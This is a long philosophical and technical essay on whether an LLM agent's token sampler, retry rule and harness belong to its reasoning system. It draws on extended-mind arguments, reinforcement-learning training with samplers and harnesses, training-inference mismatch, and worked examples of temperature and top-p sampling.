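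Functionalism offers a standard because it identifies a mental state by the role it plays. *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* notes that Clark has come to call his view "extended functionalism". But the philosopher Mark Sprevak argues that this standard counts far too much as part of the mind. Functionalists want to allow for Martians who think even though their heads work very differently from ours, so they have to define mental roles loosely, and a loose definition also fits a great many objects outside people's heads. Sprevak concludes that functionalism implies a much more radical extension of the mind than Clark and Chalmers wanted, which he takes as a reason to doubt functionalism.

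Imagine a Martian whose head contains a random picker, a counter that stops at three and a device that sorts the Martian's words into commands and remarks. If these are part of the Martian's thinking, then by parity an agent's sampler, retry limit and parser are part of its reasoning. The parity test would then include nearly all control code, so it wouldn't help anyone decide which parts belong to the reasoning system.

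*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* replies that functionalists can define mental states in general loosely and still define human belief more strictly. Human belief may require connections to consciousness or deliberate judgement that a notebook's records lack. This is a reasonable way to exclude notebooks, but it is hard to apply to coding agents. There is no agreed stricter definition of reasoning for them, and one copied from human reasoning might well exclude the network together with its control code.

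### The pencil that did arithmetic

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of inferring from an object's close interaction with a thinker that the object is part of a cognitive process. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy, a name Clark (2006) finds useful even as he replies to them.

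Defenders of the extended mind can answer that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. They claim only that the pencil may join a system that thinks. This answers the joke, and also the objection that a few lines of sampling code obviously can't reason. But close coupling doesn't distinguish joining a system from merely affecting it, so some other test is needed. For example, the cable that carries the developer's messages is in constant use and delivers them without difficulty, and the neural network takes them in as readily as it takes in the sampler's output.

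Adams and Aizawa also set their own condition, that a cognitive process must involve content that doesn't derive from an interpreter. An exit sign means "exit" because people treat it that way, whereas a person's thought about the exit supposedly means what it does even if nobody reads it. The retry rule's counter looks more like the sign, since the digit 2 stands for two attempts only because a programmer decided it would.

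Critics reply that nobody has a settled account of how content arises without an interpreter, and that it's too strict to demand such content of every representation in a thought. For AI agents, the condition may exclude the network as well as the sampler, because philosophers disagree about whether anything inside the network has such content. If we require such content only of the process as a whole, we can no longer use the condition to judge the sampler in particular.

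*Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* points out that many views of the mind already allow cognition to extend outside the head in principle. The radical claim is that in some cases it actually does. Similarly, proving that hand-written code could be part of some reasoning system would not settle whether Ark's 18-line loop is part of one.

### Rupert's persisting system

Robert Rupert tries to replace coupling with something more exact. In *What Is a Cognitive System?* (2019), he notes that successful models of cognition distinguish a fairly stable, integrated architecture from the passing things that help it produce behaviour on a given occasion. For a Scrabble player, memory and vision belong to the architecture, and the letter tiles are a passing contribution. He defines integration by a measure that doesn't mention location:

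1. List the mechanisms that have contributed distinctively to any kind of intelligent behaviour, and form every group of two or more.
2. For each group and each kind of behaviour, find the probability that some members contribute, given that the rest do.
3. Rank these probabilities and look for a natural gap between the high and low ones.

The more often a mechanism appears in groups above the gap, the more likely it is to belong to the cognitive system. It is also more likely to belong if it works on many kinds of task.

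Suppose the web-shop agent's logs cover 100 repairs on various projects. The sampler and the loop contributed to all 100, the retry rule to 30, and the shop's catalogue file to one. The probability of contributing, given that the network does, is therefore 1 for the sampler and the loop, 0.30 for the retry rule and 0.01 for the file. The sampler and the loop also contribute when the agent explains code or writes documentation, so they do very well on Rupert's test. The file is a passing contributor, like a Scrabble tile. The retry rule could count as part of the system or not, depending on where the gap between high and low probabilities lies and how finely the engineer divides the tasks, which Rupert leaves to empirical work.

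Rupert's measure relies heavily on the word "distinctively", because the power supply also contributes to every repair and so also has a probability of 1. The measure therefore needs another test, such as the one for specificity, to remove background conditions first.

Rupert uses the measure to argue against extended minds. Psychologists get consistent results when they follow the same people through changing materials, which suggests that at least one integrated system exists inside the skin. An extended account has to include that inner system, the outside objects and the interactions between them, and then adds a second, larger system on top. Unless the larger system is integrated in the same way as the inner one, Rupert thinks the addition explains nothing. (Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity, but reach the opposite conclusion. They find it needlessly complicated to mention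 the notebook in every explanation of what Otto does.)

We could try the same argument for the network alone. In Liu and Han's experiment, exchanging the network affected the outcome of hard tasks more than exchanging the harness did. Because every run also had a sampler and a loop, the results are equally good evidence for a stable system inside the network that meets changing materials outside it and for a stable system made up of the network, some sampler and some loop. Agents also have no equivalent of the human body, which gives psychologists a natural unit to follow.

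### When the core is in dispute

The extended-mind argument starts with a person whose mind nobody doubts and asks whether that mind extends beyond the head. Otto, for example, carries a notebook, trusts it and acts on it. People disagree about whether an AI agent has a mind to begin with, so it isn't clear what would extend into the sampling code or orchestration loop.

Clark and Chalmers come close to this difficulty when they mention Herbert Simon's suggestion to treat a person's own memory as an external resource for her "real" inner processes. They reply that this would shrink the mind too much for most people's tastes. That reply relies on strong shared intuitions about roughly how large a human mind is, and we have no such intuitions about the size of an agent's mind.

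The network may not be the core of the system. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner (2025) proposes using language models as one component of a larger system, where they would play the part that inner speech plays in people, instead of treating them as candidates for general intelligence. He thinks a bare language model can't be an agent because it combines the writing of millions of people with different outlooks and has no steady goals or lasting memory of its own past. If someone insults a chatbot, it may answer angrily, but deleting the insult from the prompt removes all trace of the anger.

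One of Buckner's examples is a robot from Google called Inner Monologue. One module describes the scene in words, another reports whether an action succeeded, and people can add comments. All this text goes into the prompt of a language model, which proposes the next step. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the robot so, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

If we compare Otto to the robot's language model, the success detector is a resource the model uses. We could instead compare him to the robot's whole control system, with the language model as his inner speech. The coupling conditions don't help us choose, because they make the network look like an extension of the loop about as well as they made the sampler look like an extension of the network. In the web-shop agent, the loop never completes a round without calling the network, gets an answer without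 difficulty, and runs the requested command without checking it.

How plausible each description is depends on the agent. Buckner's larger system would have memory, perception, imagination and control of its own, and Ark's loop has almost none of these. Buckner acknowledges that some people who report hardly any inner speech still reason well. They do worse at judging rhymes and holding words in memory, but not noticeably worse at switching between tasks. By contrast, the rest of Ark could not find a bug without the network. The inner-speech comparison therefore suits a robot with several capable modules much better than a coding agent with a short loop. Buckner also allows that such modules may have to take on executive and self-monitoring roles before a language model's output counts as steps in reasoning.

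If we start from the process, as Shiller recommends, we don't need to choose a core. Parity then means only that a part's location and packaging don't matter.

### The harness as a cognitive environment

Researchers who build agents have begun to borrow from this debate. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, describes the harness as a cognitive environment that sets the agent's "practical cognitive boundary". The harness controls what enters the network's context, what the agent keeps between sessions, which tools it can call and which actions need approval. The review concludes that agency emerges from the model's coupling with this environment, not from the model alone.

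Their argument relies on Donald Norman's idea of a cognitive artifact. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognising it on paper, without enlarging anyone's memory. Similarly, stored project notes mean the network doesn't have to work out a project's conventions every time, and a fixed format for tool calls means it doesn't have to invent one.

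This explains well why harnesses can help, but it better supports the claim that they influence an agent's reasoning than the claim that they are part of it. If the list makes the task easier, the shopper's own abilities may be enough for the easier task, and we can explain her success without counting the list as part of her mind. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, uses the term embedded cognition for this more cautious view that thinking depends heavily on outside objects but doesn't include them. He notes that a historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that the economy was not part of the invasion.

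In their review, Zhou and colleagues cite Clark and Chalmers but explicitly decline their stronger claims about what a mind is made of. The review instead draws an engineering lesson, that the boundary between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance. Elsewhere Zhou and colleagues go further and describe the agent's intelligence as distributed across the network, the memory stores, the tools and the rules that constrain them. They do not test that claim against the embedded alternative.

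The phrase "cognitive boundary" also covers parts that work very differently. Zhou and colleagues apply it to the sandbox, a sealed-off area that shapes reasoning by limiting which files and networks the agent can reach. The retry rule and the sampler also limit what the agent can do, but unlike the sandbox, they move its work forward. The retry rule starts another round of work after a failure, and the sampler supplies each new token, on which the next prediction depends.

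## Testing whether network and control code were fitted to each other in training

The sampler supplies every token on which the next prediction depends, but a different sampler could do the same job. The network would be more closely connected to a particular sampler or loop if training had shaped it to work with that one. Whether this happens depends on the kind of training.

### Training on given text and on sampled text

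A language model's first training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict existing text. Suppose a training text contains run_tests at a point where the network gives that token a probability of 0.30. The training program adjusts the weights so that the probability rises slightly, and does the same for the other tokens in the text. It minimises

L(θ) = −Σ_t log P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

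where x_t is the token at position t. The network always receives the actual text up to that point, even where it would have predicted something else. Engineers call this teacher forcing. No sampler runs, so pretraining can't fit the network to one.

In reinforcement learning, the agent generates its own training material. It produces rollouts, which are complete outputs or courses of action. A program scores them, and the training program makes the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more probable. If R(o) is the score of an output o, and D_λ is again the decoding procedure with settings λ, the aim is to maximise

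J(θ) = E[R(o)], with o drawn from D_λ(P_θ)

Training changes only the weights θ, but the score depends on both the network and the sampler. In the cup problem, raising the network's 0.999 probability for each correct order would improve the score if the sampler draws at random, but not if it always takes the most probable token.

### One update of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an early and influential case. DeepSeek trained a network called R1-Zero to reason by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained network. One update went as follows:

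1. The training program took 32 questions with answers that code could check.
2. The network and sampler generated 16 outputs for each question. The temperature was 1, which leaves the network's probabilities unchanged.
3. Code scored each output for a correct answer and for the required format.
4. The program compared each score r_i with the other scores for the same question, giving an advantage A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
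5. It changed the weights to make outputs with positive advantages more probable and outputs with negative advantages less probable.

Suppose four of the 16 outputs are right and score 1, and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The last step then increases the objective

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i ( min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i) − β D_KL ) ]

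ρ_i = π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q)

Here q is the question, G is the number of outputs (16), π_old is the network that generated them and π_θ is the network under training. The clip function limits how much an update can gain from a single output, and the term β D_KL penalises the network for moving too far from a reference copy. π_old and π_θ differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and used them for 16 successive updates, so the weights had already changed 15 times before the last update.

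This method needs random draws. If the sampler always took the most probable token, all 16 outputs would be the same, apart from rounding effects. Every score would then equal the mean, and the network would have nothing to learn from.

A stop rule also applied during R1-Zero's training, capping outputs at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 tokens after that. Accuracy and output length both jumped when the limit rose. This doesn't prove that the weights had adapted to the old limit, because a higher limit also lets the network finish answers that would have been cut off. Over the whole training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

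### Training inside the deployed harness

By 2026, some companies were training networks together with the orchestration loop. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a coding network that Cursor trained in the same harness that the deployed agent uses, with equivalent tools. A rollout is a whole session, in which the network requests tools and the harness runs them and adds the results to the context. The score depends on whether the resulting code is correct, concise and well engineered. It therefore depends on the agent loop's Parse, Update and tools as well as on P_θ and D_λ.

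The update resembles R1-Zero's, but Cursor doesn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation. That division exaggerates trivial differences when all the rollouts for a task are about equally good. Generation and training run at the same time, and the software can replace the weights mid-rollout, so the network that finishes a rollout may differ slightly from the one that began it.

When a session gets long, Composer 2's network also summarizes its own work and continues from the summary, whereas hand-written code does this job in Ark. The final score applies to the summary's tokens too, so training discourages summaries that omit important information. Cursor found that this led to fewer errors than using a separate prompt to condense the context.

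This training had side effects, such as the network leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, and Cursor occasionally added rewards to correct such behaviours. Cursor reports 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, but both scores come from its own harness, so they can't show how much the network depends on that harness.

### Keshet's claim about sampling in training

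Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, writes that "Sampling is not used during training and is applied only at inference." The sentence follows a description of teacher forcing and is true of pretraining. Keshet also extends his conclusions to reasoning models, which he describes as ordinary generation with added intermediate steps or a search over candidates, but the quoted statement is false for networks such as R1-Zero and Composer 2.

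The training program does treat finished rollouts as fixed text and never adjusts the sampler, but this does not make Keshet's claim correct, because the sampler helped determine which text the network learned from. Some networks do finish training on supplied text. For its largest network, *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports training separate experts by reinforcement learning, merging their weights and then refining the result with supervised fine-tuning, which again uses teacher forcing. Even there, sampling had already influenced the weights during reinforcement learning. The error does little harm to Keshet's main argument, which is about meaning and commitment rather than training history.

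### When the two programs disagree

Reinforcement learning normally uses one program to generate rollouts, often vLLM or a similar engine built for speed, and another to compute the changes to the weights. Both programs load the same weights, but because of rounding they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

Small differences can add up over a long rollout. *P1-VL* (2026), which trains a network for physics olympiads, gives the correction for a whole rollout as a product:

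ρ = Π_t π_train(a_t | s_t) / π_rollout(a_t | s_t)

Each factor is the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for one token a_t, given the context s_t. If every factor is 0.99, the product after 1,000 tokens is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and the rollout has almost no weight. If every factor is 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and one rollout can outweigh all the others. Real factors lie on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but the product is still unstable. *P1-VL* therefore uses the geometric mean of the factors, which is 0.99 in the first case however long the rollout is.

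Weighting data by such ratios is called importance sampling. The exact ratio removes a bias but can add a lot of noise. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that, in a network they measured, the upper bound on the error of an update was over 20 times higher with the exact ratio for each token than without correction. Training programs therefore usually cap the ratio or discard tokens for which it is extreme. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks run. Composer 2's training program avoids this by reusing the sub-network choices made during generation.

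Delay is a second source of mismatch, because the program that generates rollouts may still be using old weights. Li, Zhou and Lan separated the two sources in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by training a small Qwen network on a number puzzle for 40 steps. The network solved 8.2% of the test puzzles before training and 46.5% after training with neither problem. The table shows the results when the generating program used coarsely rounded numbers or kept the initial weights throughout.

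| Correction | Coarse rounding | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling, with a capped ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

At each position, score centering subtracts the average update that the generating program's probabilities would give the weights. It works well against rounding, whose error is nearly constant. Old weights are harder to correct for, because each biased update increases the difference between the two copies of the network, which then biases the next update. On a larger network, importance sampling began to fail at step 11. The correction Li and colleagues propose includes giving the generating program fresh weights when this failure begins.

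*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch develops during training rather than being a fixed numerical fault. It stabilises training by lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, when outputs suddenly get longer. The two accounts may be compatible, because Li and colleagues' runs were short and the growing part of their mismatch also comes from the weight updates.

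Other corrections discard whole rollouts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) discards rollouts with a large mismatch only if they scored below average. *CARM* (2026) tested this restriction on a network with 9 billion parameters. Accuracy on three years of AIME problems was 60.28% with the restriction and 75.63% when the mismatch check also applied to rollouts that scored well.

Most of these failures come from differences between two versions of the network's own arithmetic or weights. The code that picks a token from the probabilities could be identical in all of those cases, so they don't prove that a network depends on its sampler.

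*DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes a mismatch that does involve the sampler. During training, DeepSeek uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, then rescales them. With a share of 0.8, the web-shop agent's sampler would keep read_file and run_tests, drop edit_file, and draw run_tests with a probability of 0.30/0.85 = 0.35. A training program that ignored the cut-off would use 0.30 instead. DeepSeek therefore records which tokens the sampler excluded and excludes the same ones when it computes the update. This makes the sampler's rule part of the function that training optimises. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had already used a top-p mask inside reinforcement learning, before current reasoning models existed.

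### Fitting the code to the network

Engineers also adapt control code to a network they already have. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a method for improving harnesses automatically, the agent comments on its harness before and after it learns whether it succeeded at a task. If it complains about an existing part, it must cite evidence from the run. Proposed changes can involve tools, prompts, memory, sub-agents or the software between them.

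*Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trains networks to write harnesses for another system that solves the tasks. On one set of 19 kinds of task, the average score was 0.304 with harnesses written before this training, 0.400 after supervised training and 0.501 after reinforcement learning. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) changes both an agent's harness and its weights, and adopts each kind of change only if it passes a separate test.

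Training can also fit the sampler to the network. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, added two small modules to existing networks. At each token, one module predicts a temperature and the other a top-p cut-off from the network's internal state. An ordinary cut-off blocks this kind of training, because a small change in the threshold usually either has no effect or removes a token entirely. During training, Wang and colleagues therefore used a gradual cut-off that shrinks the probabilities of tokens beyond the threshold. They trained the modules for 400 steps without changing the network's weights.

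The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Network | Always the most probable token | Random draw at temperature 1 | Learned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.50% | 42.59% | 46.05% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.58% | 34.76% | 37.37% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.25% | 56.05% | 56.54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.50% | 56.64% | 58.13% |

The modules also responded to instructions. When a prompt asked for low diversity, the average temperature fell by 0.11 and the average cut-off by 0.06. With further training, such instructions changed the settings in the intended direction over 95% of the time.

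*Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the sampler of a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps. The learned sampler controls which blanks to fill at each step. Samplers can therefore no longer be assumed to be hand-written, and an argument that excludes them from the reasoning because nobody trained them would not apply to learned samplers.

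### The integration argument

The evidence of fitting suggests an argument for counting control code as part of the system that reasons:

1. Reinforcement learning changes the network's weights according to how well the network works with particular control code.
2. The trained network therefore depends on that code, and does noticeably worse with other code.
3. If training has fitted one part to another so that it depends on it, both belong to the mechanism that does the task.
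4. So the control code used in training belongs to the mechanism that does the agent's reasoning.

The first premise is true of R1-Zero and Composer 2. It is false of a network that has only been pretrained, although that network also needs a sampler to produce a chain of tokens. The argument therefore can't establish a general requirement for being a constituent. Something can become part of a system without having developed in it, as a donated kidney does in the recipient's body.

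### The pianist and her piano

A pianist who practises for years on one piano adapts her touch to its keys, so she plays worse for a while on a different one. A technician may also adjust the piano to suit her. Each has been fitted to the other, but the piano isn't part of the pianist. This example counts against the third premise if "the mechanism" means the thing that thinks.

A defender can answer that the piano is still part of what produces the music. That seems right, but it weakens the conclusion. By analogy, Cursor's harness would be part of what produces the completed task, a repaired program. It wouldn't follow that the harness is part of the chain of reasoning within a round, just as the piano's hammers aren't part of the pianist's decision to slow down.

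Speculative decoding is a harder case for the defender. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a draft module that DeepSeek trains alongside the main network so that it keeps up with the network's changing predictions. The module's training signal never reaches the main network. The module is fitted very closely to the network, but with the exact acceptance rule, removing it would not change the probability of any output. So close fitting doesn't make a component part of the reasoning when the reasoning is described at the level of tokens.

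### How easily can the sampler be replaced?

The second premise also looks doubtful for samplers, because engineers change them all the time. *p-less Sampling* (2025) describes a method that needs only the network's next-token distribution, so anyone can use it with an existing network. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, switching from random draws to the most probable token lowered scores on the mathematics problems by between 0.1 and 5.1 percentage points. The learned settings, which were not used in the networks' own training, did better on average than either of the usual ones.

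These comparisons don't quite test the premise. The networks have different training histories, and temperature 1 isn't necessarily the setting their developers used for rollouts. DeepSeek used a temperature of 1 in the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning and lowered it to 0.7 in the second, because higher temperatures in that stage made the text incoherent. The three samplers in the table also do the same basic job, and a network that can work with several samplers still needs one.

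Users can't always change the sampler, either. According to *Empty Commitments* (2026), OpenAI's service for GPT-6.1 Sol fixes the temperature at its default. That may be a product decision, so it isn't evidence that the network would do badly at another temperature.

For harnesses, the evidence of dependence is stronger but uneven. DeepSeek-V3.2's context code keeps the network's earlier reasoning while tool results come in and discards it when the user sends a new message. Some harnesses, including Terminus, present tool results as user messages, so the code discards the reasoning after every tool call. DeepSeek recommends turning reasoning mode off in such harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the network scored 46.4 with reasoning in Claude Code and 39.3 without reasoning in Terminus, but this comparison changes both the harness and the reasoning mode. On SWE-bench Verified, the network scored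 between 72 and 74 in several harnesses and in a run without reasoning mode.

### Measuring dependence

To test the second premise properly, an experimenter would start with two copies of the same network and train one with control code A and the other with control code B. The tasks, the scoring and the amount of training would be the same. She would then test both networks with both kinds of code. With invented scores, the result might be:

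| | Tested with A | Tested with B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with A | 70% | 60% |
| Trained with B | 61% | 69% |

Write S(A, B) for the score of the network trained with A and tested with B. The average advantage of using the code from training is

½ [S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A)]

which is 9 points here. If the second network had instead scored 69% with A and 59% with B, the result would be zero. Code A would then simply be better, whichever code a network had trained with. A test of only the first network can't distinguish these cases, because its scores are the same in both.

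Published studies usually contain only part of such a table. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), developers used Claude to help write an agent's instructions, then tested them with 21 open-weight networks on 17 tasks. If Claude does better with these instructions, they may fit Claude especially well, or Claude may be the stronger network. To find out which, one would also need to develop instructions with another network and test Claude on them.

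The experimenter should also remove code completely where the agent can run without it. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained game-playing agents with a mask that blocked illegal moves, and also tested them with the mask removed after training. The same could be done with a retry rule or a top-p cut-off. The sampler as a whole has to stay, since without one there is no chain to score.

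If the agent does worse after the change, the experimenter could train it briefly with the new code. If the network recovers after a few updates, it depended only shallowly on the old code. She would also have to repeat the original training several times, since two training runs with the same code can produce different networks.

A large, lasting loss would support the second premise but would not answer the pianist's objection to the third. Training history is more useful for choosing the settings for other tests. Craver and colleagues require a part's activity to stay within a similar range across their experiments, so temperature 1 is an obvious place to start for a network trained on rollouts at that temperature.

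## Whether the network or the token sampler makes a choice

Changing the sampler's settings may change which tool the web-shop agent calls, even if the network, the context and the random number stay the same. When someone says that the agent "chose" to run the tests, either the network, which gave run_tests a probability of 0.30, or the sampler, which returned it, could have made the choice.

### What the settings do

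The simplest rule is greedy choice, in which the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the agent always reads the file. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this can make the text repetitive.

Temperature, written T, divides every raw score before the softmax step. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the power is 2. The squares of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 are 0.3025, 0.09 and 0.0225. Dividing each by their sum, 0.415, gives about 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely token even more likely, and one above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software usually treats that setting as greedy choice.

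Like top-p, top-k shortens the list of candidates, but it always keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their total probability. With k = 2, it drops edit_file, just as top-p does with a share of 0.8. But if one tool had a probability of 0.95, top-p with these settings would keep only that tool, while top-k would still keep a second one.

The table shows which tool the sampler returns for two of the random numbers used earlier, 0.62 and 0.91. The last column gives the entropy, which measures in bits how much uncertainty the draw resolves.

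| Setting | read_file | run_tests | edit_file | Tool at 0.62 | Tool at 0.91 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | read_file | read_file | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | read_file | run_tests | 1.04 |
| T = 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | run_tests | edit_file | 1.41 |
| T = 2 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 | run_tests | edit_file | 1.54 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | read_file | run_tests | 0.94 |

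At a temperature of 1, the sampler's random draw of 0.91 caused the agent to overwrite a file whose contents it had never seen. With the same draw, the agent would have run the tests instead if the temperature had been 0.5 or top-p had been 0.8.

### How much is left to the draw

The network does most of the narrowing before the sampler draws a token. A uniform draw from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would settle log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. The network's prediction removes about 15.2 of these and leaves 1.4 to the draw. The bits in the table look large because a draw among three equally likely tools would settle only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58.

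At many steps the draw settles almost nothing. If one token has a probability of 0.999 and a single alternative has 0.001, the entropy is

0.999 · log₂(1/0.999) + 0.001 · log₂(1/0.001) ≈ 0.01 bits

So any answer to which part chooses may have to vary from token to token.

### A fixed rule with a random input

The Gumbel-max trick, by which an engineer could build the sampler into the network's last layer, adds random noise to each token's score and takes the largest result. It works equally well with the logarithms of the probabilities:

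log p_i − log(−log u_i)

Suppose the random numbers u_i for read_file, run_tests and edit_file are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.20.

| Tool | log p | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_file | −0.60 | 0.09 | −0.51 |
| run_tests | −1.20 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
| edit_file | −1.90 | −0.48 | −2.37 |

The sampler returns run_tests. We can see why the trick preserves the network's probabilities by treating −log u_i as the time until an alarm clock rings at random, with an average wait of one minute. Dividing that time by p_i raises the average wait to 1/p_i minutes, and the token with the largest sum is the one whose clock rings first. For clocks of this kind, the chance of ringing first is p_i divided by the total of all the p's, which equals p_i because the p's add up to 1.

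A random draw is therefore greedy choice applied to noisy scores. The rule is fixed, and all the randomness is in its input. Because the sampler both follows a rule and acts by chance, we can't use that distinction to decide whether it makes a choice.

Hydari and Iqbal note that softmax also appears in economics as the multinomial logit, a standard model of how people choose between options such as the bus and the car. Economists can derive it from the same kind of noise, but in their model the noise usually represents things that matter to the traveller and that the researcher can't see, such as a heavy bag. The sampler's noise has nothing to do with the catalogue bug, so the shared formula doesn't make the sampler's draw a choice like the traveller's.

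### Shiller's odd samplers

Derek Shiller thinks that the sampler uses the relevant mind, if there is one, but isn't part of it. Companies spend enormous sums on training a network, whereas a sampler is a short script that anyone can replace halfway through a sentence without changing the network's parameters. He imagines deliberately odd replacements. One always returns the third most probable token. Another returns the token whose probability has the highest digit sum. A third returns a focus group's favorite among the leading candidates.

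In the web-shop agent, the first of these would call edit_file every time. The digit rule would call read_file, because 5 + 5 is greater than 3 + 0 or 1 + 5. Neither rule changes the forward pass that produced the probabilities. Shiller finds it strange to let such a script have so much control over what we think the system believes or feels.

This argument is convincing for a single prediction. For a chain of reasoning, the odd samplers are evidence for the opposite view, because they show that how much a selector contributes depends on how it selects. In the cup puzzle, a sampler that always took the third most probable order would write a wrong order after every swap. Similarly, a clock with a feather for a hammer doesn't strike, which is a reason to count the hammer among the parts that do the striking. The focus group is an even harder case for Shiller, because its members would understand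 the candidates and could turn the text towards their own opinions over a few hundred tokens. If they did, most people would call them co-authors.

Shiller also warns against reading a high probability as a commitment. Suppose a network learns mostly from libertarian texts and partly from socialist ones. After "taxation is", it gives "theft" a high probability and "just" a lower one. It can predict both kinds of text well without being committed to either view.

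Shiller's most extreme case is a network trained to put 99% of its probability on two nonsense words, "foo" and "bar", and to spread the last 1% over ordinary words in the usual way. If the sampler discards the nonsense words, the text looks normal, and Shiller sees no reason to credit this network with less cognition than any other. But the system never writes the network's most probable token, which is a problem for the view that the network chooses and the sampler merely carries out the choice. The example is compatible with Shiller's own claim about where the mind is, since he doubts that networks want to give any particular response.

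### A model defined as a pair

Others define the model to include the sampler. In *Heads or Tails*, Simmons (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over tokens paired with a sampling function. The function takes the distribution and a number between 0 and 1, and returns a token.

Simmons asks when such a model simulates a fair coin. Suppose that, for any request to toss a coin, the network gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. The model answers "Heads" every time with greedy choice but is nearly fair with top-2 sampling. In a test, the distance from a fair coin was 0.500 with greedy choice and about 0.011 with top-2 sampling, on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities. Fairness depends on the network as well as the sampler, because a network that gives "Heads" a probability of 0.90 fails under both methods.

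The ability to act like a coin therefore belongs to the network and sampler together. That doesn't make the sampler part of the reasoning, any more than a piano is part of the pianist. But it shows that we can't always tell what a system does from its network's probabilities alone.

### Keshet's case against choice

Keshet denies that either the network or the sampler chooses. He is writing about moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must have states that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. For example, someone who promises to visit a friend can later recognise that she has kept or broken the promise. Keshet likens language models to a thermometer, which malfunctions when it displays the wrong temperature but doesn't make a mistake from its own point of view.

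He argues that random sampling makes outputs vary but doesn't give them an author. This seems right, since tossing a coin before every sentence wouldn't make a person's statements more her own. He thinks the argument also applies to reasoning models, because selecting among candidates by likelihood, consistency or an outside score doesn't require recognising a reason as a reason.

A functionalist would reply that a state has meaning because of its causal role, so a network whose states play the right roles has everything meaning requires. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful for the system. But functionalists usually also care about the organisation between input and output. They would also say that being meaningful *for* a system is a matter of how the system uses its states, whereas Keshet assumes, without arguing for it, that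 something more is needed.

Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if its causes fully determine it, as long as the chooser responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a language model's behaviour. A compatibilist could object that this only describes how the model works and leaves open whether it responds to reasons, just as describing the chemistry of nerve cells leaves open whether a person does.

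An engineer could test whether the web-shop agent responds to reasons by putting the contents of the catalogue file into the context and checking whether the probability of read_file drops, since the agent would no longer have a good reason to open the file. Any drop would happen in the network, while the random number would be the same with or without the reason. On a compatibilist account, the network is therefore a much better candidate for the part that responds to reasons, although the experiment wouldn't show that the agent regards the action as its own.

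### Tokens at which the answer forks

Researchers can test when an outcome becomes settled, though experiments can't establish whether a network has commitments. Suppose two words are equally likely at some point in a chain of reasoning, and the agent reaches the right answer 90% of the time after one and 30% of the time after the other. Sampling resolves one bit of uncertainty about which word comes next, but only about 0.30 bits about whether the answer will be right. If both words led to the right answer equally often, sampling would resolve none of the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right. Researchers have to generate many continuations from the same point to estimate these rates.

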